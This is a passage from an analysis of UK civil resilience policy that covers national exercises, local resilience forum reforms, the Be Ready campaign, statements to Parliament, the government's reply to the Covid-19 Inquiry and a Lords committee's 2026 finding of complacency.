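The growth is real, and senior officials' attendance matters because they make many of the decisions in a crisis. But the total includes people who have since changed jobs, and it does not measure how well anyone performed after the course. The training is also for crisis response, which may not be where the government most needs to improve. Sian Jones of the National Audit Office told the Lords committee that government was generally "much better at response than it is at preparedness".

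### National exercises and Pegasus

Exercises are a better test than attendance figures because they show whether people can use a plan under pressure. The National Exercising Programme previously concentrated on natural events and accidents. In the Framework, the government extended it to hostile acts by other states and promised to test the whole chain from ministers to local responders. It restarted the programme in 2023, and two major exercises took place that year, one on a national power cut and one on a terrorist attack.

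In the Action Plan, ministers promised a national exercise every year. The 2025 exercise covered a pandemic caused by a new disease and was the first of its kind for nearly a decade. The 2026 report mentions no national exercise for 2026, and the next one it names is the home defence exercise planned for 2027.

Exercise Pegasus was the largest pandemic exercise the UK had held. Over three main days, it involved UK departments, the devolved governments, public agencies, local resilience forums, businesses, charities and academics. The Cabinet Office reported that the initial findings had shaped the Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of March 2026, and it aimed to produce a full report in winter 2026. The exercise shows that the government can bring these organisations together. To show how ready they are, the full report would have to state which plans failed, who must correct them and when they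 will be tested again.

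## Local forums, public preparedness and accountability to Parliament

Council staff generally run local resilience forums, whose members compile a register of local risks and write a joint response plan. The legal duties belong to the individual members, so a forum has little authority of its own. In the Framework, ministers promised to pilot reforms by 2025 and to strengthen forums across England by 2030. Lord Harris, of the National Preparedness Commission, told peers in January 2023 that forums were to be "strengthened and better resourced", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). However, the government had promised only to consider options for funding them.

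### From eight pilot areas to five trailblazers

In 2023 the government named eight areas to pilot the reforms. The Stronger LRF Trailblazer programme, which began in April 2025, has five: Cumbria, Greater Manchester, London, Northumbria and Suffolk. In its 2026 report, the Cabinet Office did not mention the eight pilots or explain why fewer areas were taking part. Possible reasons are the general election between the two announcements and the extra money a smaller group leaves for each area.

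Each trailblazer area is to have a chief resilience officer, a senior post dedicated to leading the forum's work, and elected local leaders are to have a clearer role in overseeing that work. Matt Boughton of the Local Government Association told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that forums should answer to local leaders, and that the trailblazers were making forums more visible to them. In the foreword to the 2026 report, the Security Minister wrote that the government had introduced five chief resilience officers, but according to the main text, recruitment for the fifth post was still under way.

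The housing and local government ministry is providing a further £3.5 million for 2026/27, an average of £700,000 per area. England's other 33 forums are outside the programme, and the Cabinet Office gave no date for extending the reforms to them. Sian Jones of the National Audit Office told the Lords committee that she wanted departments to help every forum reach the same level of capability. Testing the reforms in a few areas first makes sense, but it could temporarily widen the gap in capability between those areas and the rest.

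The government is collecting evidence that could show whether the reforms work. It began assessing forums' capabilities in September 2024 with a pilot on evacuation and shelter, community resilience and local coordination. Later assessments have covered subjects such as flooding, cyber attacks, water shortages and excess deaths. The Cabinet Office wrote that this work had produced "rich data" on preparedness but included none of it in the 2026 report. It also said, without giving evidence, that the trailblazer areas were already benefiting. Comparing their assessment results with those from other areas would help test that claim.

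### What the review of the Civil Contingencies Act could change

Boughton, who leads a council in Kent, said that when taps ran dry in the west of the county, bottled water had to come a long way and the water companies did not have enough staff to hand it out. Some people travelled for 40 minutes to a collection point where supplies had run out within two hours. Although utility companies must share information as Category 2 responders, Boughton said councils had trouble getting it from them. He wanted utilities to become Category 1 responders, with the same planning duties as councils.

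The review of the Civil Contingencies Act could make that change. The Cabinet Office has asked people who work in resilience for their views and planned more detailed discussions for autumn 2026, before the review reports in March 2027. It wants "targeted changes" rather than a new system. The most definite proposal is to give a formal role, possibly as responders under the Act, to mayors and strategic authorities, which are groups of councils that work together across a region. According to Defence Online, ministers also announced a consultation on the role of mayors in July 2026.

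The government has become more cautious about a new duty for Category 1 responders to "establish and maintain" partnerships with voluntary, community and faith groups. It consulted on the duty in July 2025. In its reply that December, it promised more analysis and said it would consider options that did not need a change in the law.

Peers want to go further and give forums legal status, with clear responsibilities and lasting funding. This would make it harder for a later government to let the reforms lapse. It could also make it unclear who was accountable if a plan failed, because the forum and its members would both be responsible. Any new law would therefore have to state which duties moved to the forum and which stayed with the council, police force or utility.

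### What the public survey found

In the Framework, the government promised to survey the public every year by 2025. In 2023 it said the first results would appear in 2024, but it did not publish them until July 2025. The *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness* asked how people saw the risks they faced and how ready they were.

Eleanor Parker of the UK Resilience Academy told the Lords committee that people understood the risks well and could picture them, but found it harder to see which preparations would be useful or which to do first. She concluded that official communication had perhaps focused too much on hazards and threats, and too little on the benefits of preparing.

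The second set of results was due in summer 2026, but it is unclear whether they have been published. Annual figures matter more now that the government is running a national campaign. If officials carried out the second survey before the campaign began in October, the third survey will be the first that can show any effect of the campaign.

### The Be Ready campaign

In December 2023 the Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, announced a single government website on preparing for emergencies and a campaign to promote simple steps households could take. Advice for households went online in May 2024. The campaign, called Be Ready, began on 22 October 2026, almost three years after it was announced.

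The campaign's main advice is to be able to manage for three days without normal services, so that emergency workers can help those who need it most. The UK Government's *Are you emergency ready?* (2026), the campaign's home page, has a checklist of supplies and a link to the free Priority Services Register, which utility companies use to identify customers who may need extra help. According to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), France, Ireland and the Netherlands also use a three-day target. The campaign will run for three years, with early advertising aimed at older people and families with young children. More than 500 organisations have agreed to share its messages.

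The day after the government launched its national resilience campaign, PoliticsHome's *Government Criticised Over "Lacklustre" National Resilience Campaign Launch* (2026) reported complaints about the launch. In *Action stations*, written for the think tank the Institute for Government, Driscoll (2026) pointed out that Sweden had sent its citizens a guide to crisis and war almost two years earlier. He also doubted that people would listen, noting that the response to a nationwide phone alert about wildfires in August 2026 was largely "eye-rolling". Driscoll added that the government had a poor record of preparing itself. The business department did not know that a pandemic exercise was taking place in 2016, and departments acted on few of the exercise's lessons.

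Other critics think the campaign is too mild. The Lords committee wrote that ministers should stop being "squeamish" about the threats the country faced, including hostile acts by Russia, China and Iran. The PoliticsHome opinion piece *The public want the full truth about the threats they face* (2026) argued that half-truths could do more harm than good. The Be Ready home page mentions cyber attacks, but the government's announcement concentrated on storms, wildfires and other severe weather.

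Dan Jarvis, Security Minister at the time of the launch, argued that households that could prepare would reduce pressure on emergency services. Laura Scott of the British Red Cross said that clear and trusted advice might save lives. The government had worked with charities to make the advice suitable for people who use food banks or have insecure housing, and many of the recommended steps cost nothing.

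Parker's account of the survey supports this practical approach. If people already understand the risks but do not know what to do, a checklist will help them more than another warning. Candour still matters because people need to know why they should buy supplies. Williams (2026), in *Are we ready?*, saw clear signs of a positive response in sales figures but did not give the figures. Peers want a booklet for every household, which would also reach people who do not use the internet.

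### Why the UK Resilience Forum is having an "inaugural" meeting

The Cabinet Office called the autumn 2026 meeting of the UK Resilience Forum "inaugural", despite the meetings in 2023, probably because it was counting from the Action Plan. Its 2026 report described the forum as a "strategic resilience forum", the phrase used in the plan for the body ministers promised to establish.

In the *Deputy Prime Minister annual Resilience Statement* in December 2023, Dowden told MPs that, as the forum's chairman, he had "regularly convened" emergency services, local responders, industry leaders and charities. It is unclear whether the new forum met in autumn 2026 as planned.

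### Annual statements to Parliament

Ministers also promised a yearly statement to Parliament on risk and resilience. They have made three in four years.

| Year | Minister | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Oliver Dowden, Deputy Prime Minister | Spoken statement to the Commons on 4 December |
| 2024 | None, as far as the public record shows | None |
| 2025 | Pat McFadden, Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster | Spoken statement to the Commons on 8 July, with a written statement the same day |
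| 2026 | Darren Jones, Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister | Statement in July, probably spoken |

The 2024 election may explain why there was no statement that year. McFadden announced the resilience review to MPs that July and gave them an update in October, but the update covered only biological security. In its July 2025 reply to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government described the 2025 statement and promised to "continue" making one each year, without mentioning the missed year. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 8th July 2025* (2025) has the text of McFadden's speech, which peers considered two days later. Defence Online reported that Jones had "delivered" the 2026 statement, which suggests he gave it orally.

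The statements let MPs question a senior minister, but they are not an independent account of progress. In 2023 Dowden listed new structures, strategies and funding, including £10 million for research on risks to the economy and public finances. He did not say that any action was late, and he presented the overdue UK Resilience Academy as a new announcement.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the government's answer

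The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (Module 1), published in July 2024, covered preparedness before the pandemic. The Inquiry found that the UK had prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic and that its system for emergencies was too complicated. Its ten recommendations included better risk assessment, simpler structures, stronger leadership from the Cabinet Office, a UK-wide strategy, better data and regular pandemic exercises with published findings. The Inquiry also called for public reports on preparedness, regular use of red teams and an independent statutory body for whole-system emergencies.

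By July 2025, the government considered two of the Inquiry's ten recommendations complete, those on simpler structures and public reports. It cited a single ministerial committee, the National Security Council (Resilience), for the first. It cited the annual statement for the second, although it had apparently made no statement in the year the Inquiry reported.

The government accepted the recommendation on leadership only in part, by having the Cabinet Office share the lead on whole-system risks with departments. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply while the Cabinet Office coordinated the rest of government. The government set out this division in the Amber Book, its manual for central crisis management, in April 2025. It argued that having the Cabinet Office take over departments' work would make it less clear who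 was in charge.

The government rejected a single strategy for the whole UK as "unwieldy", because the devolved governments have their own responsibilities. It also declined to create a statutory body, but agreed that more outside scrutiny would reduce the risk of groupthink. In April 2026 Jarvis confirmed that the independent panels on whole-system risks were the government's response to this recommendation, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026).

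### What the auditors told Parliament

In March 2026, Sian Jones of the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, told the Lords committee why departments might neglect preparation. She said they needed better data to decide what to spend on prevention, and better incentives to plan beyond the normal public spending cycle. Her example was a £49 billion backlog of property maintenance caused by years of inconsistent investment. She argued that weak resilience is poor value because the government pays more later.

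Jones also described how responsibility could get lost between organisations. The environment department is responsible for flood risk and delegates much of the work to the Environment Agency, while local bodies respond to floods. Each may do its own job without anyone checking that the whole arrangement works.

Her colleague Mfon Akpan suggested that the government consider appointing a chief risk officer, an idea the Public Accounts Committee had also supported. This official would look across departments and bring the right people together without taking over their duties. Akpan said that the merger creating the COBR Directorate had "done something" to improve matters, but that responsibility for some risks, including cyber attacks, still lay elsewhere. She also wanted independent challenge, because a chief risk officer would still be part of government.

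### The Lords committee's charge of complacency

The National Resilience Committee published its conclusions in *Are we ready?* on 16 November 2026. Peers wrote that the government "appears complacent" and that the country was underprepared. They thought too many plans dealt with one emergency at a time, when several could happen together or trigger one another. They were also concerned about supplies. The UK imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China, and its last antibiotic factory closed in 2025.

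The committee of peers wanted a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a chief resilience officer at the top rank of the civil service. It wanted the Prime Minister to make the annual statement to Parliament, new regional centres to connect national decisions with local forums, and companies to have a legal duty to test how they would cope with serious disruption. It also wanted the government to publish regular results showing how well the UK meets NATO's seven requirements for civil preparedness, which the UK signed up to in 2016. Parliament could then compare ministers' descriptions of progress with a fixed measure.

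The proposal for a dedicated minister addresses a real problem. According to Westminster Brief, an MP pointed out in a Commons debate in June 2026 that the Security Minister worked across the Cabinet Office and the Home Office but still did not cover the full range of risks. A Cabinet minister with only this job would have more time and seniority. However, that minister would not control the budgets for hospitals, power stations or flood defences, and other ministers might pay less attention to resilience if they saw it as somebody else's responsibility.

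The evidence that the government has been slow to deliver is stronger than the evidence that it has been "complacent". That word is a harsh description of a government that has held a national pandemic exercise, started a public campaign and begun testing local capabilities, and peers accepted that it had shown "the right ambition".

The government does not appear to have published a reply by early December. It normally answers Lords committees within two months, so a reply is likely in January 2027. Before the report, it held that departments should remain responsible. Angela Eagle, then a Cabinet Office minister, told MPs in June that the risk assessment gave departments "clear accountability", according to Westminster Brief's *National Resilience Planning* (2026). Ten days after the Lords report, the government published the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set*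 (2026), a 79-page guide to what departments should do. It had promised the guide by the end of 2025.

### Should an outside body check the government's work?

Ministers have good reasons to keep responsibility for the plans. They control the money, can ask Parliament to change the law, and have to answer to MPs when something goes wrong. An outside body could recommend more spending on every risk without having to decide what to cut. Much of the evidence is secret, which would limit what such a body could publish.

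These arguments have less force against the body that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed, which would only inspect plans and report on them. It would have no power to run a response, so the government's warning about confusion over who is in charge does not apply. The existing alternatives also leave gaps, because the new panels will examine one whole-system risk at a time and ministers could stop convening them without asking Parliament. Only Parliament could abolish a body it had set up by law.

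No statement was made in 2024, but a statutory body with a duty to report every year would have had to publish its findings despite the election and the change of government. The Lords committee did not include such a body among its key recommendations. A statement by the Prime Minister would still be the government's account of its own work, but if an independent report came out first, MPs could ask the Prime Minister about specific failures the statement left out.
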